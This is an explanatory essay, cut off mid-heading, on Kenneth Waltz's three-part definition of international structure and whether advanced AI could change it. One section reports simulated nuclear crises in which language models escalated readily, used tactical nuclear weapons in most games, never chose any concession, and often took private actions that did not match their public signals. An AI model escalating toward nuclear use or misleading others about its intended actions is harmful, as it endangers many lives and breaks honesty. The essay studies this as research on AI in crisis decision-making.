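# Waltz's three-part definition of international structure and whether advanced AI could change it

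## What Waltz meant by the structure of the international system

Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) was an American political scientist who founded neorealism, a theory that explains much of what states do by their position in the international system. He set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). It centres on a three-part definition of a political system's structure: the system's ordering principle, the functional differentiation of its units, and the distribution of capabilities across them. Students of international relations still learn this definition and argue about what it leaves out.

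If one country gained an overwhelming lead in AI, that might change the structure of world politics or only the ranking of the states within it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) see some chance that the United States will acquire very powerful AI well before anyone else, partly because a small early lead might compound into a large one. Some writers expect such a lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other means to dominate the whole world. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible. But even people who agreed on the size of the lead could disagree about whether it changed the structure of world politics, because people ordinarily use "structure" much more loosely than Waltz, who gave it a narrow meaning.

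### Why the definition leaves out what states are like

Waltz wanted to explain why international outcomes look much the same from one century to the next, even though states' governments, aims, weapons and alliances change greatly. Kings, parliaments and communist parties have all armed against strong neighbours and sought allies against them. Waltz reasoned that if the causes lay inside states, outcomes should have changed as the states did. Since outcomes changed much less, he concluded that some cause must be at work in the system as a whole.

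Waltz called it reductionism to explain the whole by its parts, as when a writer explains war by capitalism or by the bad character of dictatorships. He thought that most earlier "systems theories" of international politics had the same fault. They treated the system as the sum of states' attributes and interactions, but a system defined that way is a result of what states do, so it cannot explain what they do. *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (Ruggie, 1983), a review essay on Waltz's book, traces his alternative to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that a combination of elements has properties that none of them had alone.

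Waltz's method depends on four terms. Units are the major political actors, which today are states. Process is the pattern of their dealings with one another, including trade, diplomacy, alliance and war. Structure is the arrangement of the units, and the system is the structure together with the interacting units. Ruggie finds these definitions somewhat circular but thinks their intention is clear. Waltz wanted to use structure to explain behaviour, so he left behaviour out of the definition of structure to avoid using behaviour to explain itself.

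Waltz therefore left out of his definition both the attributes of the units, such as their ideology, form of government, economic system and leaders, and their interactions, friendly or hostile. He distinguished two senses of "relation", how units deal with each other and how they stand to each other, and included only the second. A captain, for example, outranks a sergeant even if the two have never met. During the Cold War, dealings between the United States and the Soviet Union swung from the Berlin blockade to arms control and back to hostility, but their standing hardly changed. They remained the two strongest states, with nobody above them.

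The debate about an AI lead shows how much Waltz's definition leaves out. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their account, much depends on what game theorists call a state's type, here its appetite for exploiting an advantage, which rivals cannot observe and which may change when new officials take over. Much also depends on signals, such as public promises that would be damaging to break. Neither belongs to structure, because type is an attribute of a state and signalling is an interaction between states. Structure does include the size of the American lead relative to other states' capabilities, and the absence of any authority that could hold the United States to its promise.

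Someone who knows only the structure cannot say whether a particular rival would launch a preventive war, which may be what a government most wants to know. Waltz accepted this limitation. His theory concerns the pressures on states, and Ruggie points out that even its best-known prediction is only that states will try to balance against power, and that whether a balance results depends on much else, including information and the attributes of the states involved.

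Waltz also defined structure in specifically political terms, starting from authority, or who has the right to command whom. His contemporary Immanuel Wallerstein, a sociologist, likewise thought that one must start from the whole, but for him the whole was a capitalist world economy in which a rich core trades on unequal terms with a poor periphery.

### The three parts, in a government and among states

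Waltz introduced the three parts with the example of a national government, where all of them are easy to see. The first is the ordering principle. In the United States it is hierarchy, in which some units (here, officials and agencies) have a right to command and others have a duty to obey. A general takes orders from the President, and a lower court follows the rulings of a higher one. The second part is functional differentiation, the formal division of tasks among institutions. Congress makes the laws and provides the armed forces, the President commands those forces, and the courts interpret the laws. The third part is the distribution of capabilities, or how strong the institutions are relative to one another. This can change without a constitutional amendment, as when a President with a large staff and a popular war dominates a Congress that hemmed in a weaker predecessor.

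Real governments are messier than this sketch, as Waltz conceded. Neither Congress nor the President is simply the other's superior, and no legal text lists every duty of every office. For his purpose, people only needed to agree broadly on what each body does and how far its legitimate power extends. The sketch leaves out which party holds the White House and which bills pass, because those concern attributes and processes rather than structure.

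The ordering principle among states is anarchy, by which Waltz meant only that no state has a right to command and none has a duty to obey. A strong state can threaten or bribe a weak one into compliance, and often does, but it has no authority to give orders. Waltz derived self-help from anarchy, meaning that states must provide for their own security because no higher authority will. They still sign treaties and join alliances, but each has to consider what will happen to it if the others break their word, since it has no court or police force to turn to.

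States show little of the functional differentiation found within domestic political systems. Denmark and China both make and enforce laws, raise taxes, run courts and maintain armed forces. China does so on a vastly larger scale, but the tasks are much the same, and each country decides for itself how to carry them out. Waltz called such states like units. He thought anarchy kept them alike, because a state that left a vital task to another would be at that state's mercy. Because a feature that does not vary cannot explain variation, he dropped functional differentiation from his account of international structure, a step that Ruggie disputes.

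The distribution of capabilities is therefore the part of the structure that can vary while anarchy lasts. An obvious objection to including it is that power is an attribute of states, and Waltz had promised to leave attributes out. He replied that capabilities belong to states, but their distribution belongs to the system. For example, you can learn the size of a country's arsenal by studying that country alone, but to learn that only two countries have arsenals that large, you have to compare all of them. In practice Waltz counted the great powers, and their number is the system's polarity. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with more multipolar. The result is what he called "a positional picture", which shows where states stand but not what they are like.

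Ruggie reads the order of the three parts as an order of depth. The ordering principle is deepest, and observers know it only through its effects. The distribution of capabilities is nearest the surface, where it strengthens or weakens pressures that anarchy has already created. Ruggie does not think Waltz carried this idea through, but it is still useful for thinking about AI. A national lead in AI would begin as a change in the distribution of capabilities, and it is difficult to say whether the lead could grow large enough to disturb the deeper parts.

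### The market analogy

How can an arrangement that nobody designed have any effect on the states within it? Waltz borrowed his answer from economics.

When Waltz wrote of a structure that rewards some conduct and punishes other conduct, he meant that it works the way a market does. Each firm tries to make money by producing what it can sell and watching what its competitors charge. No firm sets out to create a market, but together they produce a going price that none of them chose. A single firm among many can do little about that price. If it charges more, its customers leave, and if its costs are higher than its rivals', it loses money on every sale. Firms that hit on a successful practice grow, and others copy them or fail. After a time the survivors resemble one another, whether or not their managers understood why the practice worked.

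Competition may produce an outcome that every firm dislikes. Each firm would prefer to raise its prices and work less, but because they are all chasing the same customers, they work harder for a lower rate of profit. Interviewing the managers about their aims would not reveal this result, which is why Waltz thought that a theory built from the aims of the units would miss it. The number of firms also matters, because two dominant firms can watch each other and keep prices up in a way that two hundred cannot. Economists therefore classify markets by the number of important sellers.

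Waltz applied each step to states. A government looks after its own country's security without intending to create an international system, but many governments doing so at once create one that none of them can change alone. A state that neglects its defences or misses a military innovation puts itself at risk. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, other European powers adopted versions of the Prussian general staff and mass conscription, though their constitutions differed greatly. In Waltz's account, states imitate the successful "or fall by the wayside". The same reasoning suggests that rivals would copy a leading country's AI programme as best they could, and Patell and Guest worry that foreign governments might do so recklessly to keep pace.

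The analogy has limits, some of which Waltz pointed out. Firms compete under a government that enforces contracts and forbids violence between them, whereas states have no such protection. He also observed that many firms die but few states do. If badly run states seldom disappear, elimination shapes states less than it shapes firms, and the theory has to rely more on fear and imitation.

### The assumption that states want to survive

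Waltz assumed that states, at a minimum, seek to survive. He was explicit that this was a simplification made to build a theory, much as economists assume that firms maximise profit while knowing that real managers also want prestige or a quiet life. He allowed that beyond survival, states' aims range from conquering the world to being left alone. Some states may even value another goal above their own continuation, such as merging with their neighbours into a larger union. Waltz asked readers to judge the assumption by its usefulness. It is appealing because a state must survive to pursue any other aim, so survival comes before nearly everything else a government might want.

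Waltz held that balance-of-power politics will prevail wherever the order is anarchic and its units wish to survive. He did not need to assume aggressive rulers or hostile ideologies, because even two peaceful states have reason to monitor each other's strength if they cannot be certain of each other's future intentions.

The assumption also explains why a large AI lead would alarm other governments even if the leading country had done nothing with it. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the extreme case, in which a country uses a decisive advantage to undermine another's survival. They argue that a government that thought this likely might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Their argument requires only that this government find the threat credible.

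### Advanced AI in late 2026

Advanced AI means AI systems able to do most of the intellectual work on which economic and military power depends, up to and beyond the level of the best human experts. Patell and Guest use a similar term, "powerful AI", for systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Several American developers are openly trying to build such systems.

The AI systems of late 2026 are strong but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much coding agents, AI programs that carry out software work by themselves, speed up the company's own research. The agents now complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents did well at monitoring the training of new models but failed at about three quarters of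 the complex programming tasks involved in running finished ones. Two days after OpenAI's report, the evaluation organisation METR published its own assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

AI research is the work to watch here because AI that speeds up the development of better AI is one way a small national lead could compound. But for now, these figures all describe what certain units, or companies inside them, own and can do. Waltz never thought that was enough to show a change in how states stand in relation to one another. He considered nuclear weapons the greatest unit-level change in modern history, yet he wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that they had left the anarchic structure of international politics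 unaltered.

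## How to tell a change of structure from a change within it

Waltz could say this of nuclear weapons because he had already defined a change of structure. His 1979 book draws one criterion from each part of the definition. A new system replaces the old one if the ordering principle changes, as would happen if states came under a government entitled to command them. A change in the functions of differentiated units also counts, but only within a hierarchy, so this criterion does not apply among states. Waltz also called a change in the distribution of capabilities a change of system, in both anarchies and hierarchies.

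In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz tied changes of structure to changes in the number of great powers. Smaller shifts in capabilities do not qualify. The criterion about capabilities, read literally, would include them, and the world would then have a new system every year because some economies always grow faster than others. A change in which states are the great powers does not qualify either. Ruggie points out that the multipolar system lasted three centuries while its leading members changed. Spain and Sweden fell out of the first rank and Prussia and Russia entered it, but there were always more than two great powers.

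### The wording of 1979 and the wording of 2000

By 2000 Waltz was using the terms differently. In an article that year, he answered colleagues who thought the end of the Cold War had made realism obsolete. He agreed that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it describes are gone, but wrote that only changes "of the system" would have that effect, not changes "in the system". He distinguished changes of polarity from changes of weaponry, because polarity is part of structure, but he denied that either had transformed the system. After a real transformation, people would need another name for international politics, and the past would no longer help them predict it.

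By Waltz's 1979 wording, the collapse of the Soviet Union produced a new system because it left one great power where there had been two, whereas by his 2000 wording the old system continued with a different structure. Ruggie's review had already leaned towards the later usage. It described a shift in the configuration of capabilities as change within the system and kept "change of system" for the passage from anarchy to hierarchy. But Ruggie also wrote in the same review that the Second World War transformed a multipolar system into a bipolar one, so neither he nor Waltz used the terms very strictly.

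Waltz's view of the world had changed less than his vocabulary. In 1979 he was following his analogy with markets, so a change in the number of great powers meant a new kind of system. In 2000 he was asking whether anything had made a theory of anarchy obsolete, and a change in the number of great powers could not do that. The difference in wording still matters for AI, because two people could agree that AI had left the United States as the only great power, quote Waltz accurately, and disagree about whether the system had changed.

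A transformation replaces one ordering principle with another. A change of polarity is a change in the number of great powers while anarchy continues. A unit-level change alters what states are, own or do, but not how they are arranged. A new development is therefore a transformation if someone has acquired the right to command states. If no one has, but the number of great powers has changed, it is a change of polarity. If that number is the same, the change is at the unit level, even if it has altered many lives.

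Ruggie explains that an alliance does not change the number of great powers, because it is only one of the means by which states pursue their interests, and its members can leave it. A multipolar world therefore stays multipolar when its great powers line up in two hostile camps, as they had in Europe by 1914, even though it looks bipolar. By the same reasoning, a bipolar world stays bipolar when a superpower loses an ally. A pact among several countries to share AI chips and models would be a unit-level change unless it fused them into a single power.

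A change within the structure also does not become a change of structure by spreading to every state. In 2000, the developments most often said to have transformed international politics were democracy, economic interdependence and international institutions. Waltz argued that even if every state became a democracy, the structure would remain anarchic, because no outside authority could assure any state that its friends would not become enemies. He used an example from the political scientist Christopher Layne. In 1898 Britain and France, both fairly democratic by then, came close to war over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. Layne credits the peaceful outcome to their fear of third parties, and Waltz asked how the two could have fought with Germany in the background. Universal adoption of AI would likewise leave the structure anarchic, because each state would still have to provide for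 its own security even if every government ran its ministries and army with AI.

Changes of polarity get a grade of their own because, in Waltz's theory, the number of great powers alters how all of them behave. Waltz compared two crises between allies. In 1914 Germany was one of several near-equal powers. It felt bound to follow Austria-Hungary into war, and could not risk disciplining it, because losing its one major ally would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 the United States was one of two superpowers, and its allies needed it far more than it needed them. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal without American consent, the United States disowned them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, at little risk to itself.

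Waltz also thought that each kind of system produces its own characteristic mistake. With many great powers, governments miscalculate who threatens whom and who will resist. With two, each watches the other so closely that it overreacts. He considered miscalculation worse, because overreaction costs money and perhaps leads to a limited war, while miscalculation can lead to war among the great powers themselves. Ruggie disputes this ranking, complaining that Waltz used "stability" in two senses, so that multipolarity is more stable if the word means durability and bipolarity is more stable if it means the absence of system-wide war. But both men treat the number of great powers as a cause in its own right, and a new weapon does not count as a change in that number.

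The modern state system offers no example of transformation. On Ruggie's account of the theory, anarchy itself is the reason, because states tend to combine against any power that looks likely to rule them all.

### Nuclear weapons as the reference case

If any weapon could have altered the structure, it was the nuclear bomb. With conventional arms, Waltz argued, a government can believe that it might win a war and that it could bear losing one. Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler each grew strong enough to provoke a coalition that defeated him, and one ruler's defeat did not deter the next ruler. Nuclear weapons destroy the belief that defeat would be bearable. Waltz argued that leaders become unwilling to gamble when they have to estimate how many of their own cities they would lose in a war.

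Deterrence, or discouraging an attack by threatening retaliation, becomes easier as a result. An attacker with conventional forces can sensibly go ahead if success is probable, but one facing nuclear weapons would need to be certain of success, so the possibility of retaliation is enough to stop it. Relative strength also loses its importance. Under conventional conditions, a country's safety depends on how its army, economy and generals compare with its neighbours'. Once a state has a second-strike force, which would survive an attack and could devastate the attacker in return, extra warheads neither make it safer nor increase the threat to others. Waltz found the continued American and Soviet build-up beyond that point puzzling and thought its causes lay inside the two countries.

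For centuries great powers had fought more wars than minor ones, and a state's international standing had been a better predictor of its wars than its internal character. After 1945 this pattern reversed, and poor and weak states fought most of the wars. Waltz himself concluded that a change at the unit level had sharply reduced a structural effect.

Waltz could call nuclear weapons a unit-level change because warheads belong to individual states. Acquiring them gave no state the right to give orders to the rest, and they did not determine the number of great powers. In the chapter on military affairs in his 1979 book, Waltz observed that the world was already bipolar in the late 1940s, when the United States had few atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Britain, France and China later built nuclear arsenals without reaching the top rank. He argued that the two superpowers stood apart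 because each had an economic and scientific base large enough to exploit any military technology at the frontier, which a medium-sized country does not gain by building a bomb. The two would still have been far more powerful than everyone else without nuclear weapons, which reinforced bipolarity but did not cause it.

Waltz's ranking of the causes of peace between the superpowers became awkward once bipolarity ended. MacDonald (2018) recounts in *Saving Grace or Achilles Heel?* that Waltz's 1979 book treated bipolarity as the main cause and nuclear deterrence as a supporting one. Within a few years, Waltz was giving nuclear weapons much more of the credit. Then the Soviet Union fell, the number of great powers dropped to one, and no great-power war followed. If polarity governs the danger of war, that change should have put the peace at risk. Waltz attributed the continued peace to nuclear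 weapons.

MacDonald accepts everything Waltz says about nuclear weapons but uses it to argue against his theory. Waltz meant the theory to explain such things as peace among great powers by structure, yet his account of that peace relies largely on a cause he himself placed at the unit level. If one unit-level cause can override structural pressure, others might too. The spread of democracy, the growth of trade or a change in how nations see one another could each help explain the long peace, and Waltz could no longer dismiss them merely because they are at the unit level.

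MacDonald goes further, arguing that possessing nuclear weapons undercuts all three parts of the definition. It weakens anarchy, because a nuclear state has little fear of invasion. It differentiates the units, because nuclear states treat one another differently from everyone else. It also makes the distribution of capabilities less important, because beyond a certain point nobody needs to compare forces.

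Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argued that fear of what anarchy might bring had led important states to change their behaviour in order to change the structure. The democratic industrial countries had formed a community whose members no longer prepared to fight one another. Lebow took this as evidence that states can escape the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others feel less safe.

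Waltz answered criticism of this kind by limiting what he claimed for structure. In his 1986 reply to critics, *Reflections on Theory of International Politics*, he wrote that structures "shape and shove" without determining what states do, and that states can resist that pressure. Two years later, he repeated that causes at the two levels interact, so looking only at the units leads to error. He accepted unit-level explanations of particular wars and used structure to explain why war recurs. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), he called nuclear weapons a tremendous force for peace and rejected the common belief that deterrence is precarious, rather than playing down their importance to protect his theory.

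MacDonald reports another defence, which holds that the real cause of peace is deterrence, and that deterrence belongs to structure because it is a relationship that depends on how nuclear weapons are distributed among states. He replies that nuclear powers have avoided major war with one another even when their forces fell short of what Waltz's reasoning required. Another problem with the defence is that if the spread of a single weapon counted as the distribution of capabilities, every important weapon would change the structure, and Waltz's distinction between a change of structure and a change within it would be worthless.

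The objection weakens Waltz's explanation of peace more than his way of sorting changes. A nuclear state may fear invasion less than others do, but it still has no government above it, so anarchy in Waltz's sense survives. Nuclear states also tax, police and defend themselves much as other states do, which is all that "like units" requires. MacDonald's point about capabilities is harder to answer. If great powers with secure arsenals can stop comparing their forces, a change in the number of great powers should matter less to their safety, and polarity explains less of what happens. The grades therefore show where a change takes place but are a poor guide to how much it matters, since a unit-level change can decide whether millions of people live or die.

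### AI in weapons, intelligence, cyber operations and crises

Military uses of AI mostly repeat the nuclear pattern. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries that are already exploring how AI could support human judgement in a crisis, for example by finding patterns in intelligence or planning for contingencies. The paper also reviews earlier writing on the dangers, nearly all of which concerns how states would behave.

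An autonomous weapon, one that picks and attacks targets without a person approving each strike, is something a state possesses, like a warhead. The analyst Paul Scharre has warned, in work that Payne cites, that such systems may act faster than people can deliberate. This could start a war that neither government wanted, but it would not give either government authority over the other. The weapons would change polarity only if they lifted some country into the first rank or pushed one out of it. The nuclear record is a reason to doubt that they would, because Britain and France acquired the most powerful weapon ever made without rising into the first rank.

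AI could also change how well governments assess their rivals, which bears on one reason polarity matters. Waltz explained that governments in a multipolar world have to estimate the strength of several rivals and guess how firmly their coalitions will hold, and that the uncertainty multiplies as the number of powers grows. AI that made the estimates more reliable would reduce this danger of multipolarity but leave the number of great powers the same. If rivals used AI to deceive one another more skilfully, the danger would grow instead. Either way, AI would change the effects of the structure without changing the structure itself, as nuclear weapons did.

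Cyber operations, in which one state breaks into another's computer networks to spy or sabotage, are interactions between states and so belong to process. They could change the structure only by changing states' relative capabilities. A state able to switch off its rivals' power grids and command systems at will would have reduced those rivals' capabilities, and an attack that disarmed a nuclear rival would be the extreme case. Whether the structure had changed would then depend on how many great powers were left, regardless of whether the weapon was software.

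Crisis decisions are made within states, the units of Waltz's theory. The theory treats each state as a single actor, so it makes no difference whether a king, a cabinet or a computer program gives the order. It does matter for nuclear strategy. Payne cites James Johnson's argument that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make a state's reasoning opaque, which would disrupt the careful signalling that deterrence depends on. He also cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could seem more credible because people had less control over carrying them out. A government might therefore choose to give up some control to frighten its enemies. That would be a new and disturbing strategy within the existing structure.

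Unlike nuclear weapons, advanced AI could change the economic base of national power, because by definition it does the intellectual work on which that base depends. Waltz could say that nuclear weapons left the ranking of states much as it was because they did not change that base. An AI system that designs a better missile is a unit-level change, like the missile. But one that multiplied a country's scientific and industrial output would directly affect what, for Waltz, separated the superpowers from other states. Even then, polarity would change only if the number of great powers changed, though the nuclear precedent gives much less assurance in this case that the number would stay the same.

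### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In February 2026, Payne tested how three language models would act if they made the decisions in a nuclear crisis themselves. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three companies have since released more capable ones. Each model led one of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a stronger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games used seven scenarios, including a dispute that tested an alliance, a contest for resources, a fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

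Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. It chose the action from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through protest and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, without the numbers Payne used to score them. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts, and told only the side whose action had been replaced.

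The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning during the games. At least one side made nuclear threats or raised its alert level in every game, and both did so in 95 per cent of them. Actual use of nuclear weapons was also common. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
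| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row needs careful reading because both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen something extreme but short of that, and the accident rule escalated the choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war itself, which it did once, by the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario.

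Time limits made a great difference. In the nine games without a deadline, Claude won every match against another model and GPT-5.2 lost every one. In the twelve games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75 per cent of its matches and Claude won 33 per cent. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from 175 on Payne's scale, which is a level of nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond the threat of strategic strikes. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and wrote in its assessment that GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Payne warns that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

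The signals were no more reliable. On average, the models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. Claude did so in 84 per cent of low-stakes moves, but once a crisis had turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini matched its signals only half the time at any level, so its opponents never learned when to rely on them.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a token gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in roughly 650 choices. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. When the models backed down, they did so only by using less force. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate without teaching them to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

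All this is evidence about how actors behave. Every game had the same structure in Waltz's sense, with two great powers and nobody above them. The outcomes differed because different models were playing or because there was a deadline, and neither is part of structure. A follower of Waltz might reply that his theory, which is meant to explain why different units in the same position act alike, predicts the shared refusal to concede. But Payne never varied the number of great powers or put an authority over the players, so the games cannot show whether the refusal came from their position, from similar training or from the rules of the contest. A version with five powers, or with an umpire able to enforce a settlement, would test the effect of structure.

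The results bear more directly on what Waltz said about nuclear weapons. He expected them to make almost any leader cautious, but three quite different models used them readily. Payne cites work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were also markedly more aggressive than human national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models in these games had no cities to lose, and Waltz thought the fear of that loss would make leaders cautious, so the results are weak evidence of how a government with an AI adviser would act. If governments did hand such decisions to systems that behaved this way, that unit-level change would undo the benefit of an earlier one, the spread of caution through nuclear weapons. War among great powers would become more likely, even though anarchy and the number of great powers stayed the same.

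### A wider sense of "structural"

Writers on AI safety often call dangers of this kind structural, but they do not mean what Waltz meant. Their usage goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Most discussion at the time sorted the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system fails or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this overlooked how a technology can also change the situation in which people act, so that sensible people with working systems end up worse off. They ask, for instance, whether AI creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, and whether it makes competition more like a winner-take-all race. They chose "structural" because social scientists commonly contrast structure with agency, the choices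 of particular people.

That is a reasonable use of the word, but much broader than Waltz's. It includes incentives, expectations and the state of technology, nearly all of which he deliberately left out. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a summary of the article by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives as its leading examples the destabilising effects that AI might have on nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict. Both are unit-level changes on the scale used here, since they alter what states own and how they deal with one another. A trade-off between safety and performance affects a company or a ministry. Waltz would have counted the belief that a race has only one winner among the attributes of the states that hold it.

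Even writers sympathetic to the idea of structural risk find it hard to define. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, accepts that sorting dangers into accidents and misuse misses a great deal. But it also warns that reserving the label for risks in which structural causes are especially important makes the category vague. Most harms have several causes, and some of them are nearly always features of the wider situation. Waltz's definition of structure, by contrast, is fairly sharp, and it leaves out many of the dangers that worry people most.

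The two senses are closest when structure is the cause and AI development is the effect. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the 2019 article's heading for this as "Structure's effect on AI". A government may rush an AI system into its armed forces before testing is finished because it fears that a rival will do so first and no authority can restrain them both. Waltz called this pressure self-help. Anarchy helps explain the haste, and it is still there when the system enters service.

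## Ordering principle: anarchy, hierarchy and the cases between them

Waltz argued that violence, which people often associate with anarchy, does not distinguish world politics from much of domestic politics. In the hundred years after Napoleon's defeat, the most destructive wars took place within states. By some estimates the Taiping Rebellion in China, which began in 1851 and lasted 13 years, killed 20 million people, and the American Civil War killed about 600,000. He also cited Stalin's purges, a decade of civil strife that killed 200,000 Colombians, and Idi Amin's Uganda. All these countries had governments, at least nominally.

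### Who has the last word on force

Waltz distinguished hierarchy from anarchy by how a society deals with force. An effective government has a monopoly on legitimate force, though not on all force, since burglars and rebels use it too. By "legitimate" Waltz meant only that the government maintains public agents to prevent and counter the private use of force. Citizens therefore do not have to prepare to defend themselves the way states must.

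The 1957 Little Rock crisis illustrates the right to command. The governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school. President Eisenhower placed the same guardsmen under federal command and also sent paratroopers, and the students entered the school. Arkansas had armed men, but the president had the right to overrule its governor on their use. No authority above the French government had a similar right over the French army.

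Force also settles different things within states and between them. Rebels challenge a government's claim to rule, and if they win, they take over its authority. A war between states usually settles who gets which territory or concession, and the winner comes out stronger but gains no right to command the loser.

### What self-help does to cooperation

Waltz thought that self-help makes states wary even of bargains that would benefit them. Suppose a trade agreement would make one country 20 billion dollars richer and its neighbour 10 billion richer. The neighbour has to consider that the first country might spend its extra 10 billion on arms. Insecure states therefore ask who will gain more, even if they bear each other no ill will. Scholars call this a concern with relative gains. California and Texas can ignore the question because neither expects the other to invade.

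States also worry about dependence. A country that specialises grows richer, but it relies on others for what it no longer produces, and they may cut off the supply when it is most needed. Waltz expected states to try either to control what they depend on or to depend on less, and he thought this explained both imperial expansion and drives for self-sufficiency. In 1914, as Britain's navy was changing from Welsh coal to imported oil, the government sought control of its supply by buying a majority stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company.

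States trade and cooperate, often on a huge scale, but Waltz argued that they depend on one another less than the parts of a country do. Those parts specialise so thoroughly that they become integrated and could hardly manage apart, whereas states avoid specialising that far, especially in anything that affects their defence.

### Why Waltz allowed only two principles

Many of Waltz's colleagues preferred a scale running from anarchy to competent, legitimate government. On this scale, world politics becomes a little less anarchic whenever states sign a treaty or set up an agency. Waltz thought this view came partly from confusing anarchy with chaos, which made each period of peace look like a step towards government. He counted treaties and agencies as part of process rather than structure.

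Waltz took more seriously another reason for the scale, that real societies are mixed. Some specialisation develops among states, and government departments duplicate one another's work and fight over budgets. He granted that no society is purely anarchic or purely hierarchic, but denied that mixing the two principles creates a third. Car makers compete in a market that nobody plans, but they compete within a hierarchy, so each can buy its brakes from another firm without fearing for its survival. States that set up an international court, by contrast, remain in anarchy, and how much power they give the court depends on what each thinks it can safely give up.

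Waltz's rule was to add a concept only when the existing ones could not cover something. He admitted that three or four types of order would describe the world more accurately than two. But he wanted to explain the world, and he thought that every category added for accuracy moved a theory closer to mere description.

Some cases are hard to classify. One of Waltz's examples was China from the 1920s to the 1940s, which was one country in name but looked more like several states side by side. In 1930 Mao Zedong expected revolution to spread like a prairie fire, but fighting in the hills of Hunan was hardly noticeable in neighbouring provinces, because the provinces depended so little on one another or on the capital. Waltz's other example was Western Europe, where observers could disagree about whether the nine members of the European Community were slowly becoming one state. He insisted that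 such cases do not reveal a third type, since every category has borderline cases. The classification mattered to him because people should expect very different things of China or Western Europe depending on whether it counted as anarchic or hierarchic.

### A working test for hierarchy

Waltz's discussion provides four questions to ask about any group of units, though he did not set them out as a checklist. Who may decide on the use of force? Do the units keep their own means of defence? Do they owe obedience to a superior? Can they safely specialise? The table applies these questions to four cases.

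| Case | Who may decide on force | Own means of defence | Owes obedience | Can safely specialise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 1957 | The federal government, in the last resort | A guard that the President can take over | Yes | Yes |
| Shanxi province, China, 1920s | Its military governor | Yes | In name only | No |
| France in the European Union | France | Yes, including nuclear weapons | To EU law, in the areas the treaties cover | In trade, much less in defence |
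| Hungary in the Warsaw Pact, 1956 | Hungary in law, Moscow in practice | An army too weak to resist Moscow | Not in law, but Moscow enforced it | Only on Soviet terms |

The questions about obedience and the right to decide on force carry the most weight because they come straight from the definition of hierarchy. The other two concern what normally follows from hierarchy, so they count only as evidence. For example, Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, but it still does not take orders from any higher authority.

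Arkansas is plainly part of a hierarchy. Shanxi's relationship with the national government was close to anarchy, because its governor, Yan Xishan, had his own army and arsenal and acknowledged that government mostly in words. France is harder to classify. EU law prevails over French law and French judges apply it, which suggests hierarchy. But France alone decides whether to go to war, and any member may decide on its own to leave the Union, as Britain did in 2020. On the questions that matter most to Waltz, the members are still separate states that have agreed to follow common rules.

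Hungary is the hardest case to classify. In November 1956 its government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and the Soviet army crushed that government within days. Waltz could say that the Soviet Union had strength but no authority over Hungary. His thin notion of legitimacy weakens that answer, because Stalin had also ruled Soviet Ukraine by fear, and Waltz would certainly have counted the Soviet Union as a hierarchy. A better reason to distinguish Hungary from Soviet Ukraine is that Hungary had its own ministries and army, and some of its soldiers fought the Soviet forces.

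### Lake on authority between states

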